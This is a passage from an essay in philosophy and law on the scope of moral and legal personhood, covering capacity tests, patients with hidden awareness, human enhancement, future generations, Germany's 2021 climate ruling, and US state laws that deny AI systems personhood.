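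Some philosophers make personhood a matter of degree. *What is Phenomenological Bioethics?* discusses the account of Fredrik Svenaeus, who calls infants early persons, people with partial dementia late persons and the brain-dead post-persons. This avoids the odd implication that someone becomes a person overnight. But Svenaeus takes personhood to involve a sense of having a life story, so his account doesn't help people who will never develop that sense.

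Someone who fails the test can still have some moral status. Singer gives a newborn's pain the same weight as an equal pain in an adult, and he uses the test mainly to judge the wrongness of killing. There may still be other reasons not to kill someone who fails it. In a 2010 talk published by Public Discourse, the legal philosopher John Finnis describes Jeffrey Reiman's view that a child gains equal moral status only after several years, when it begins to care consciously about staying alive. According to Finnis, Reiman can base a law against killing newborns only on the feelings and dispositions of adults, so such a law would not exist for the newborns' own sake.

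Singer had once proposed that the law recognise a right to life from one month after birth. He told the audience at Finnis's talk that he had meant this only as a pragmatic line for legislators and that his basic view was close to Reiman's. A parliament could move such a line without any new evidence about infants.

Warren later included many of the humans she had excluded. Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, says that she came to accept minimal sentience, or being an object of other people's empathy, as grounds for including them. He objects that fetuses meet the same conditions, which would undo her defence of abortion. Early fetuses probably don't meet the sentience condition, but many parents do feel empathy for them. If empathy counts, a wanted fetus might have a claim to inclusion that an unwanted one at the same stage lacks.

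### A bias towards one's own species

Defenders of capacity tests say the tests correct a prejudice that the psychologist Richard Ryder called speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Suppose that a chimpanzee can plan and recognise itself in a mirror, while a human being with a severe brain malformation will never do either. If we may experiment on the chimpanzee but not on the human, and can cite no difference except species, we seem simply to favour our own kind. The tests can also count some animals as persons, and Singer has campaigned for basic rights for great apes. The total number of persons might therefore stay the same or even rise while some human beings are excluded.

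But the charge of speciesism doesn't require any human being to lose protection. Someone who accepts it could lower the standard until the chimpanzee and the human both qualify. Excluding the human also requires step 3, the claim that a demanding mental capacity is what matters.

Chappell finds it odd that philosophers choose a capacity because it fits convictions most people already have, then use it to overturn other convictions, such as the belief that it is wrong to kill babies. A defender of the method can reply that slaveholders had firm convictions too, and that a theory that fitted every existing conviction could never correct one. But the defender still has to explain why the conviction about babies is a prejudice and the conviction about reasoning isn't, especially since the people who propose reasoning as the test are unusually good at it.

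### Nature, family and upbringing

Finnis relies on what he calls a radical capacity, the capacity to develop abilities one cannot yet use. An embryo can't talk, but given food and time it will normally become someone who can. In an example he takes from Patrick Lee, surgeons remove a tumour from Finnis's brain and with it all his memories and skills. He stays unconscious for nine months and then relearns everything. Finnis says he would be the same person throughout, and that just after the operation he would be in essentially the same situation as a newborn or an embryo. The panel's chairman, Arthur Caplan, said the patient would no longer be Finnis.

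Even if Finnis is right about the patient's survival, the patient had wanted to wake up from the operation, whereas an embryo has never wanted anything. Tooley had also objected directly to the appeal to potential. He imagined a chemical that would give a kitten a mind like ours, and argued that it would not be seriously wrong to stop the process before the kitten became self-aware. Finnis could answer that the embryo's capacity belongs to its nature, while the kitten's comes from the chemical.

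But some children are born with conditions that will prevent them from ever reasoning. To include them, Finnis has to appeal to the nature they share with other human beings rather than to anything they could develop. A critic will then ask why one individual's status should depend on what is normal for others.

People's sense of their own past gives some support to the appeal to human nature. Many baby albums now begin with an ultrasound scan, and *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* observes that most people would be surprised to hear that the scan and the later pictures show different persons. Defenders of capacity tests needn't claim that they do, because "person", like "teenager", could name a stage that the same individual enters and may leave. On that view, the album shows that the 18-year-old was once a fetus, but not that she had full moral status at that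 stage.

Jeff McMahan compared special concern for one's own species with a virulent form of nationalism. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, says she thinks family is a better comparison. She argues that a mother owes her daughter care because of their relationship, whatever her daughter can do, and that every human being, however disabled, is some mother's child.

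A relationship may create duties only for the people in it, but Kittay needs strangers to have duties to her daughter Sesha too. She can argue that every stranger was also somebody's child and depended on being treated as one, so none of them can fairly deny Sesha the same claim. A capacity theorist will reply that chimpanzees also have mothers, so this argument would extend the claim to them as well.

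Chappell's own explanation starts with how parents behave. A parent asks a three-day-old baby whether she wants more milk, and thanks a toddler for sharing a book that he may only have dropped in his sister's lap. Children acquire the relevant abilities because their parents already treat them as persons. Chappell concludes that we look for reason and self-awareness in beings we have already identified as persons, and that we usually identify them by seeing that they are human. This is a convincing account of upbringing, and a parent who waited for evidence of these abilities would harm the child. It helps less with a patient who won't respond to such treatment, since the question there is whether we should continue to identify the patient as a person.

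### "Human dignity" and "personal dignity"

*Dignitas Infinita*, published in April 2024 by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, objects to a proposal to replace "human dignity" with "personal dignity". The people proposing the change take a person to be only "one who is capable of reasoning". Under this capacity test, the unborn, people with mental disabilities and old people who depend on others would have no personal dignity. The Dicastery insists that the only prerequisite for human dignity is membership of the human species.

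Such a replacement differs from a narrowing because the wording changes and readers can object, as the Dicastery does. A charter that already protects "every person" could be narrowed without any change to its text if its readers adopted the capacity test. The Dicastery uses "person" constantly but keeps its scope wide with an old definition, "individual substance of a rational nature". On its reading, an unconscious patient has a rational nature even though he can't exercise it.

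The Dicastery also separates senses of "dignity" that people often conflate. A life in extreme poverty may be undignified, and a torturer may behave without dignity, but the poor person and the torturer both keep the dignity they have simply by existing. On this account, saying that a hospital patient "has no dignity left" does not show that she has a weaker claim to protection.

For believers, this dignity comes from God. The Dicastery says that reason alone can recognise it too, but its most accessible argument for non-believers is about security. If dignity depended on abilities, other people would have to judge who had enough of them, and history gives us good reason to fear that their judgements could be arbitrary. But the argument shows only that it is safer to treat every human being as having full status. Someone who thinks that a few human beings lack that status could also accept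 this.

The Dicastery's rule has its own drawback, because it reserves dignity for human beings. Other creatures have "a value of their own", but an animal or an artificial mind that could reason as well as we do would still lack dignity under the rule. Sometimes, too, the older scope of a word is the narrower one. The Dicastery notes that in classical antiquity "dignity" marked a person's rank, so some people had more of it than others.

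### Awareness that doctors did not detect

People can agree on the criteria for personhood and still leave out someone who meets them. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman with a severe brain injury. She had been in a vegetative state for five months, meaning she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. During the scan, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did, according to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

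Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for brain responses to instructions in patients at six centres, using data from 2006 to 2023. They asked patients to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, and checked for a response with brain scans, recordings of electrical activity or both. Of 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response.

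Doctors had already classed 101 of the 241 as minimally conscious, and 32 of these responded. The other 140 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, which implies no awareness, and 28 of them responded. So one in five of the patients whom doctors considered unconscious responded, although later writers sometimes give the figure as one in four.

These rates may not hold for patients elsewhere. Bodien and colleagues used a convenience sample, many of the patients had survived long enough to reach a specialist centre, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. The tests also miss many people. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 showed a response in the brain. The tasks require several minutes of attention, memory and understanding, so a patient may be aware and still fail them.

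A negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. If 30 of 100 unresponsive patients are aware, and the tests detect 38 per cent of them, the rate among patients who followed commands, then the tests would detect about 11 and miss 19. About 21 per cent of the 89 patients with a negative result would be aware. If wrongly excluding someone were 50 times as bad as wrongly including him, a 2 per cent chance that he is aware would be enough to include him.

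In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for neurological patients, worries that families and clinicians will deny personhood to patients whose scans show no sign of consciousness. She supports what Matthew Braddock calls precautionary personhood: when in doubt, assume that the patient is conscious. A task force of medical societies took the opposite view in 1994, describing patients in a persistent vegetative state as "unaware and insensate" and so unable to feel pain. A doctor who believed this could withhold pain relief while still believing that patients' pain matters.

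Even if a patient is assumed to be conscious, that doesn't settle whether to keep him alive, because he may be suffering. In the 1976 case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a vegetative state, her parents asked doctors to disconnect her ventilator partly because they feared she was suffering. The court allowed it, and Hawkins says a neurologist's testimony that she had lost a "cognitive sapient" state provided the moral basis. A family today could believe their daughter was aware and make the same request for her sake.

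More recent studies also suggest that hidden responses matter for recovery. *Detecting cognitive motor dissociation by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, which used light to measure brain activity, reports a good outcome after six months for three of seven patients with hidden responses and one of 32 without. These numbers are very small, but Hawkins cites larger studies that support the same conclusion. Hawkins adds, however, that about 60 per cent of patients with hidden responses don't regain even partial independence.

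The brain response shows that a patient's lack of response at the bedside is a poor reason to say that they have no mind. The patient might still fail some capacity tests. Someone who can follow an instruction understands language, but may lack the concept of a continuing self that Tooley requires.

People with dementia may lose recognition as persons years before they would fail a capacity test. Matthews argues that people treat a diagnosis as if it already meant the loss of the person, and speak of a "living death". But Alzheimer's disease usually takes eight to ten years to reach its advanced stages, and he says that most people who have it, including some with moderate symptoms, keep much of what a capacity test requires. He assumes that most people apply something like Locke's test to one another, but admits that he knows of no clear research on this.

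### Whether bioethics should drop the word

In *The End of Personhood*, Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argues that her fellow bioethicists should stop using the concept of personhood, which she calls unhelpful at best and "harmful and pernicious" at worst. She wants them to ask directly how they ought to treat a being and why, using concepts such as interests, sentience and respect.

Kramer, in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, gives three of her reasons. The concept of personhood begs the question, because philosophers take a healthy adult as their model of a person and then grant other beings moral status to the extent that they resemble one. People have used the concept to deny status to beings that have it. It also fits poorly with new cases, such as clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. Matthews adds a fourth reason, that the families of badly injured patients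 found questions about personhood puzzling and offensive. The philosopher Hilde Lindemann, whose sister Carla died at 18 months, wrote that her family would have pitied anyone who asked whether Carla was a person.

The journal printed 25 commentaries with the article. *The End of Personification* (van Till and Bunnik, 2024) supports the proposal and extends it to how scientists describe those brain cells to the public. Karola Kreitmair, whose commentary Matthews summarises, replies that the offence is a reason to avoid the word in some conversations, but not to stop trying to clarify the concept. Dov Greenbaum points to the concept's role in law and policy.

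Matthews thinks the word "personhood" still protects people with dementia. The dementia theorist Tom Kitwood and a colleague developed person-centred care, which Matthews describes as a reaction against heavily medical care that presupposed a "loss of personhood". Matthews fears that if carers spoke only of a patient's welfare, they would come to see her as someone to keep comfortable and forget that she still makes sense of her own life. Blumenthal-Barby could answer that her list also includes respect.

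Kramer would rather repair the concept, and suggests, as an illustration, defining a person as a sentient being whose interests command respect. He says this would include patients in a vegetative state. It would include only those who are still aware without showing it, because patients who have lost all sentience don't meet the definition. Many animals would qualify, perhaps including laboratory mice. A society that called mice persons would have to stop killing them or accept that persons may be killed for research. If it accepted that, being called a person would protect everyone less.

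Sakr separates moral persons from legal persons, a distinction he developed in reply to a theory that bases personhood on community. It keeps the word "person" but makes speakers say which sense they mean. He bases the moral personhood of a woman with dementia on the continuity of her body and life story, which suits someone with a long past better than a newborn. The distinction can also hide the loss of her legal protections, because an official who takes them away can truthfully say that she is still a moral person.

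Dropping "person" would expose one kind of narrowing. A doctor who could no longer say "she is not a person" would have to say that he may stop feeding her because she can't feel or want anything, and her family could dispute each part of that. But the words that replace "person" have scopes too. By calling patients "insensate", the 1994 task force denied that they could feel pain, and defining an interest as something a being consciously wants denies newborns an interest in staying alive. Warren brought infants back into the moral community through sentience and empathy, so the dispute about infants moved to what "sentience" and "empathy" cover.

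If bioethicists stopped using the word "person", it would still appear in constitutions and criminal codes, and courts would still decide whom it covers. If Matthews is right that academic ideas influence practice, courts would probably keep using the old capacity tests, and fewer philosophers would be willing to point out what is wrong with them.

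## Enhanced humans and people not yet born

Tooley, Warren and Singer proposed tests of personhood that nearly every healthy adult passes. If some people became far more capable than the rest, the standard could rise until ordinary adults failed too. Philosophers discuss this possibility in the debate over human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or implants to raise the abilities of healthy people. Nobody has created a human being with the abilities these philosophers imagine, so they rely on analogies and invented cases.

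The effect on everyone else would depend on how people used the word "person". In the earlier world of 100 beings, 90 were persons with six protections each. The table shows what could happen if ten of those 90 became far more intelligent.

| What people decide | Persons afterwards | Effect on the other 80 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same status | 90 | None | None |
| Only the enhanced are persons | 10 | They lose the name and its protections | Narrowing |
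| The enhanced get a higher status | 90 | They keep the name, but others may sacrifice them more easily | Weakened protection |

Relative narrowing, in which a word covers a smaller share of beings, would require new beings. If a laboratory added ten enhanced beings to a population of 100, of whom 90 were called persons, and people refused to call the new beings persons, the word would cover 90 of 110 beings. The enhanced beings would be excluded despite being the cleverest. Some philosophers might defend the refusal. *Weak transhumanism* cites J. Gray's 2020 argument that radical enhancement could lower someone's moral status.

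### Why more ability might not bring more status

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), defended the view in the table's first row. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, explains it by contrasting personhood, which has a threshold, with wealth, where every extra dollar makes someone slightly richer. On Buchanan's account, a being is a person if it can reason about what to do and take part in holding itself and others to account, and doing this better does not make it more of a person.

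Suppose a firefighter finds two people in a burning building and can carry only one out. One is a brilliant judge, and the other struggles to plan a week's shopping. The firefighter might choose whoever is nearer the door, but few people would say the judge has a higher moral status. If the judge had taken a drug that doubled her powers of reasoning, Buchanan would call her "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being", with the same claim to rescue as before.

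Buchanan leaves open the possibility of a higher status, warning against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes what would qualify a being for it. His argument is about status, so even if he is right, enhanced people who controlled the courts could reserve the word "person" for themselves. They would be mistaken about who is a person, but ordinary people would still lose their legal protection.

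### McMahan's second threshold

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks why the only threshold should be just below us. He starts from the presumption against killing one innocent person to save others. He thinks most people would give it up if killing one person were the only way to prevent the murder of a great many, a number he sets at roughly 1,000 for the sake of argument.

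He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. He finds it plausible that we could kill one ordinary person to save 950 supra-persons, or 900. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

On these figures, ordinary people would remain persons with slightly weaker protection. If the number fell from 1,000 to 900, the only new cases in which an ordinary person could be sacrificed would be those where between 900 and 999 supra-persons were in danger. Killing him to save other ordinary people would still be justified only if at least 1,000 of their lives were at stake.

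The example doesn't clearly show a difference in status, though. McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and are capable of much greater well-being, so each of them loses more by dying. Someone who gives everybody the same status might still accept a threshold of 900 deaths instead of 1,000 because the total loss is just as great. To test for status alone, we would have to imagine supra-persons who would lose no more by dying than we do, and ask whether 900 of them would still be enough.

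McMahan agrees with Buchanan that strengthening the abilities we already have would probably not raise anyone's status. But he thinks that enhancing many abilities at once could produce a new ability, much as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from abilities found in animals. Supra-persons might, for instance, experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

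His other example is a demanding kind of free will, which many philosophers now doubt that humans have. Many people have believed that we matter more than animals because we have it and they don't. If they were right that it matters this much but wrong that we have it, supra-persons who had it would outrank us by our own criterion. McMahan concedes that such speculations "prove nothing". They do give Buchanan a description of what might qualify a being for higher status, although nobody knows whether either ability is possible.

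McMahan says that a single threshold, with all human beings after birth above it and all animals below, "seems too congenial to be true", and he suspects self-interest or favouritism. People who insist that supra-persons would only be our equals have to accept that an enormous difference in mental capacity can leave status unchanged. That helps them defend people with severe cognitive disabilities, but makes it harder to explain why a chimpanzee ranks below us. People who think supra-persons would rank higher have to accept that mental capacity affects status, which raises the problem of excluded humans again.

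### Statuses that we could not understand

The equal status of the judge and the poor planner seems to support Buchanan, but Agar points out that either of two kinds of threshold, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, would produce it. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability changes status, while above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might.

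Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes in a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class differ widely in ability, and one of them can improve for months without changing class, but if she improves enough, she moves up to the advanced class. In the same way, all human persons might belong to one wide class, with another above it that nobody has reached. We would see equality among existing people whether or not the higher class existed.

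Agar argues by induction that there are probably levels of moral status above ours. He counts three levels so far: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning could improve without limit, he thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us. He says this argument is stronger than the case for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from Earth alone. But rocks do not matter for their own sake, so they are a poor example of a level of moral status. Without them, he has only two levels to extrapolate from, and philosophers disagree about whether even those two are separate.

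Agar answers the demand for a description. If a mental ability qualifies a being for the higher status, those who lack the ability could not properly understand it, just as someone who can't follow any step of a proof doesn't really understand the proof. He therefore thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do. He says he still finds it absurd that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

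Deferring to enhanced people about status is riskier than deferring to mathematicians about decimals. The mathematicians gain nothing from being believed, but enhanced people would be judging their own claim to a higher status, and ordinary people could not check the reasoning or easily tell whether it was sincere. In the earlier example, the hospital staff owed the retired doctor an explanation he could follow. On Agar's account, nobody could give ordinary people such an explanation of why their protection had become weaker.

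### What a higher status would cost everyone else

Agar thinks that beings with a higher status are possible, but he argues that it would be wrong to create them. He assumes that these "post-persons", as he calls them, would treat ordinary people only in ways that morality allows, but he worries that morality would allow them to do a great deal.

McMahan's example involves an emergency, in which someone dies to prevent many deaths. Agar adds what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice secures a large benefit. We already sacrifice rhesus monkeys for such benefits, in lethal experiments to find treatments for human diseases, but we don't allow these experiments on humans even when the benefit would be great. If post-persons had diseases of their own, ordinary humans would make ideal experimental subjects because we would be their closest relatives, and Agar thinks post-persons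 might be entitled to use us.

Whether post-persons could permissibly experiment on us depends on why it is wrong to experiment on us now. If we are protected because we can reason about how to act, the arrival of post-persons would change nothing. But if nobody may sacrifice us for a benefit because no being involved has a higher status than ours, post-persons would remove that protection just by existing. Agar prefers the explanation based on status, because we think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to use monkeys in research for the sake of humans.

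These cases do not favour either explanation, because carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit from them and also lack the practical reason that persons have. To separate the explanations, we would need a being that can reason as we do but ranks below another, and the only such beings under discussion are ourselves after post-persons arrive. We therefore cannot infer from the experiments on monkeys whether post-persons could experiment on us.

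Agar also doubts that post-persons would make up for the harm. A monkey may help researchers find a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey on the waiting list ahead of a human patient. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that people often mistreat animals, so this comparison breaks Agar's own assumption that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world in which people treat animals only as morality allows, and nobody knows whether monkeys would be worse off there than in a world without people.

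Douglas then imagines a world with all the present animals but no people. An observer with godlike powers can add people, which will make the animals' lives worse, partly because sacrificing animals will become permissible in more situations. But many of the people will have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is far from clear that adding them would be wrong. If adding them would not be wrong, creating post-persons might also be justified, even if ordinary people received no compensation. Ordinary people who became post-persons would also benefit, since others would need a stronger reason to sacrifice them.

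The example appeals to readers who are themselves the people the observer would add, and a monkey might judge it differently. Agar faces the opposite accusation in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), which accepts that post-persons are possible but objects that his argument against creating them favours ordinary persons. His reason for considering ordinary people first is that they already exist. On his view, we have no obligation to create post-persons, and if we don't, there will be none whose needs take priority over ours.

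Protection could also weaken less dramatically. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that most adults think they are entitled to run political institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand and that exclude children by law. Greatly enhanced people might think they were equally entitled to replace our institutions with ones too complicated for us. We could then still be called "persons" and keep our right to life and even our vote, without being able to understand what we were voting on.

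### Whether people who do not exist can have rights

Like post-persons, future people do not exist yet, but we expect there to be very many of them. Some philosophers argue that they cannot have rights. In the late 1970s Richard De George argued that a right has to belong to somebody, and that future generations, by definition, do not yet exist to have one. He did not conclude that we may treat future people however we like, since people can have duties that do not correspond to anybody's rights.

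The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had already answered this in a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and unborn generations. He argued that rights protect interests, so only beings that have interests, or will have them, can have rights. We can't name anyone who will be alive in 2200, but we know that those people will need clean water, and we can poison it now. Feinberg held that future people's rights depend on their coming into existence, and that nobody has a right to be brought into existence. He thought that if everyone now alive decided to have no children, it would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights.

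Others, including Robert Elliot, concede that future people have no rights today but say they will have rights once they exist, and that our actions today can violate those rights. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the example of a man who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child cuts herself on it a hundred years later. The man has harmed her although she did not exist when he left the glass there. Similarly, someone who buries a bomb with a timer set for 150 years breaks the rule "no person may be killed" if it kills anybody. The victim is a person when she dies, so even people who accept De George's argument can apply the rule to her.

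If people have always taken a rule to protect only the living, leaving out future people does not narrow its scope, because it never covered them. But its scope can narrow in a relative sense as the effects of our actions last longer, because the rule then covers a smaller share of the people at risk. When the worst thing a village could do was burn down its neighbours' barns, a rule that protected only the living covered nearly everyone at risk. If a nuclear waste dump endangers 90 people now and 910 over the following centuries, the same rule covers 9 per cent of them. The other 910 will have every feature that qualifies the 90 for protection except being alive now, so we have to ask whether that difference matters morally.

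### Harm when the victim would not otherwise exist

Parfit also raised a harder problem, which arises even if future people count as persons. In McMahan's version, a woman can have a child now, who would have severe cognitive limitations, or wait a few months and have a different child with ordinary abilities. If she doesn't wait, her child will have a life worth living. Waiting would not have given this child a better life, because this child would never have existed. Most people think she has a strong reason to wait, but if harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, she harms nobody by not waiting.

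This is the non-identity problem, and it also affects public policy. A decision to deplete a country's resources changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few centuries, everybody alive might owe their existence to that decision. They may have hard lives, but as long as those lives are worth living, none of them can say that a different policy would have been better for them. By contrast, the child who steps on the broken glass would have existed anyway, with an uninjured foot.

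A rule that no person may be harmed can cover future people as persons and still not protect them from a ruinous policy, because "harmed" may be read to exclude what the policy does to them. Similarly, reading "killed" to exclude letting someone die leaves some patients unprotected. A researcher who checked only whether people still counted future generations as persons would miss this narrowing.

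Parfit himself held that it makes no difference whether the better and worse lives belong to the same people. He compared two medical programmes. One would cure a disability in a thousand fetuses who will exist in any case. The other would allow a thousand women to have a child without that disability instead of a different child with it. If we could afford only one, he thought we would have no reason to prefer either, because both would lead to a thousand lives without the disability instead of a thousand with it.

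McMahan agrees that we can have strong reasons of this kind. He calls them impersonal because they don't depend on anything being better or worse for a particular individual. They would justify saving resources for the future. But when we have an impersonal reason to bring about better lives, we don't owe it to the people who will live them to act on it, so the reason doesn't rest on their moral status.

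Some philosophers therefore argue that an act can wrong a person without leaving him worse off. James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, yet the airline has still violated his rights. Future people might likewise have a right to a habitable climate, and we might violate that right even though they would not exist if we had behaved better. Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. But some might not, so his reply does not seem to fully answer the complaint.

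### The German climate decision of 2021

Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations" (translation quoted by Albrecht, 2024, of the campaign group Green Legal Impact). In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide the legal consequences of this clause.

A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but included little about the years after that. Several groups challenged it, including ten German minors, people living on German islands or near the coast, 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court partly upheld the complaints from people in Germany and gave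 parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how the targets would continue after 2030.

The judges found a duty to future generations, but described it as "objective". An objective duty binds the state, but no particular person can claim it as a right. They discussed rights under a separate "subjective" heading, where they relied on the freedom of people already alive. The young complainants would themselves have to live under whatever restrictions became necessary after 2030. The associations wanted to sue as "advocates of nature", but the judges held that the Basic Law gave them no standing.

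They reasoned from the limited amount of carbon dioxide that Germany could still emit if the world was to meet its temperature goal. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions, so using most of that budget by 2030 would leave very little room for ordinary freedoms later. In its summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court says that one generation may not use large portions of the budget while making relatively little effort to cut emissions if that would leave later generations with drastic cuts and sweeping losses of freedom.

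The young complainants risked weaker protection. In 2035 they would still be persons with the same rights, and the Basic Law would still forbid unreasonable restrictions on their freedom. But the Federal Constitutional Court explained that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how urgent climate action has become. A ban on private cars that would have been unreasonable in 2021 might be reasonable by 2035. The same text would then protect them from fewer restrictions, and the 2019 law had already made that more likely.

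The judges did not need to solve the non-identity problem, because the complainants already existed and each could compare two futures for the same person. The objective duty also avoids the problem, because whether the state has met it does not depend on who later generations turn out to be. It requires the state to leave the natural foundations of life in good enough condition that those generations are not forced into "radical abstinence".

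A duty that nobody can claim as a right is harder to enforce. Article 20a has legal force, because any law that restricts a living person's rights must be compatible with it. But if a policy burdened only people born after 2150, it is hard to see who could challenge it in court. Over time, lawyers who need living clients might come to read "future generations" in Article 20a as today's children, which would exclude people born after 2150 without any change to the wording.

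## Digital minds and laws that define them out of personhood

A digital mind is a computer system that has, or might have, mental states such as pain or belief. Nobody knows whether any existing system has them. Since 2022, four US states have nevertheless passed laws that stop AI systems from counting as persons, and legislators in eight more have introduced similar bills.

### What the laws and bills provide

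Idaho acted first, with a bill that State Representative Tammy Nichols introduced in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) follows the debate through recordings of the hearings. AI was not Nichols's main concern; she said the agriculture industry had come to her with worries about personhood for animals. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhuman things, she said nobody was and called her bill "proactive".

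Her first draft, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include corporations. Within a week she replaced it with a version that specified "nonhuman animals" and kept the status of any corporation, municipality or other legal entity that Idaho already recognised. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022.

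The table shows where seven states stood at the start of September 2026. At that time, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted the first four as having enacted laws.

| State | Stage reached | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Nobody may grant it personhood |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | "Person" in the state's code excludes it |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | No court, legislature or agency may grant or recognise its legal personhood |
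| Tennessee | Law, April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code excludes AI, software, hardware and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2, March 2026 | Would deny it personhood |
| Ohio | Bill | Would deny it personhood and declare that it has no consciousness |
| Missouri | Bills | Would deny it personhood and declare it "non-sentient" |

North Dakota's legislators first considered an outright ban that also named corporations. They settled on a definition, in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, that counts organisations as persons but excludes AI, environmental elements, inanimate objects and "an animal". Unlike Nichols, they didn't add "nonhuman", so the definition, read literally, excludes humans too. No court is likely to read it that way, because it also says that a person can be "an individual".

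Utah's ban is the most detailed. The Utah Code chapter *Legal Personhood* lists eleven categories that are barred from personhood, including weather, plants and astronomical objects, and defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied the list and the definitions.

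Tennessee's law covers only machines. It passed by 93 votes to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Its sponsors had also wanted to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life" and "natural person", but the official summary of the enacted version mentions only "person".

### Why published counts differ

Liebman counts two states with laws that forbid granting legal personhood to AI, Idaho and Utah. He leaves out North Dakota because its law only governs how courts interpret the word "person" in other statutes and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood. Tennessee's law, which came too late for his article, would not count by that test either. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) describes the North Dakota law as a ban on legal personhood for AI.

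Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”* (2024), which welcomed Utah's law, called Utah the fourth state to limit rights for nature, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho. Florida's 2020 law stops local governments from granting legal rights to animals, plants and rivers, so it belongs on that list but not on a list of laws about AI.

Bills are harder to count than laws. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* and *HB 1769* are the same act filed by two sponsors, one of whom had already filed it in 2025 as *HB 1462*. A count could therefore include one Missouri bill or three. The Regulatory Review found "at least nine" states with bills or laws and still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, while AI Frontiers later found twelve states.

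A Kentucky proposal could be the next to be wrongly counted among laws that define AI out of personhood. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, reported in September that a legislator wants people who use AI to commit crimes to remain criminally responsible. A state can do that without deciding whether AI is a person, so the proposal belongs in the count only if the bill turns out to also address personhood.

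### Whether anyone has lost anything

No AI system was a legal person in any of these states, so the laws have not narrowed "person". They could contribute to relative narrowing if digital minds that can suffer like people become common, because "person" would then cover a smaller share of the beings that can suffer this way.

The laws did stop judges from taking new evidence about AI systems into account. In 2021, an Idaho judge could have refused to recognise an AI system as a person because nobody had shown that it could feel or decide anything, but in 2023 a judge there had to refuse even if someone had shown that it could.

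A court that refuses to extend a word to a new case leaves the question open, whereas a statute can close it in advance. In 2022 New York's highest court declined to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a legal person, but New York can still reconsider if people learn more about elephants or change their minds about what matters. Utah's statute now settles the question before any lawyer has presented evidence. Similarly, after the Province of Canada passed its 1849 law against women voting, judges could no longer give women the vote, so women had to win it from legislators.

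Closing a category costs little when nothing that people might learn would make a difference. Nobody expects to discover that a river is in pain, so a legislator who thinks only feeling matters loses nothing by excluding rivers for good. He can't be as confident about AI systems, which change every few months and which the laws treat as a single kind of thing. (People might still want a river to be a legal person for other reasons, for example so that someone can sue on its behalf.)

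The bills in Missouri and Ohio would go further and settle a factual question by declaring AI systems non-sentient. A ban on personhood still lets legislators protect a being under another term, as cruelty laws protect dogs, which are not legal persons. But if a state declares AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes", a later law protecting "any sentient being" would not cover them unless it also overrode the declaration.

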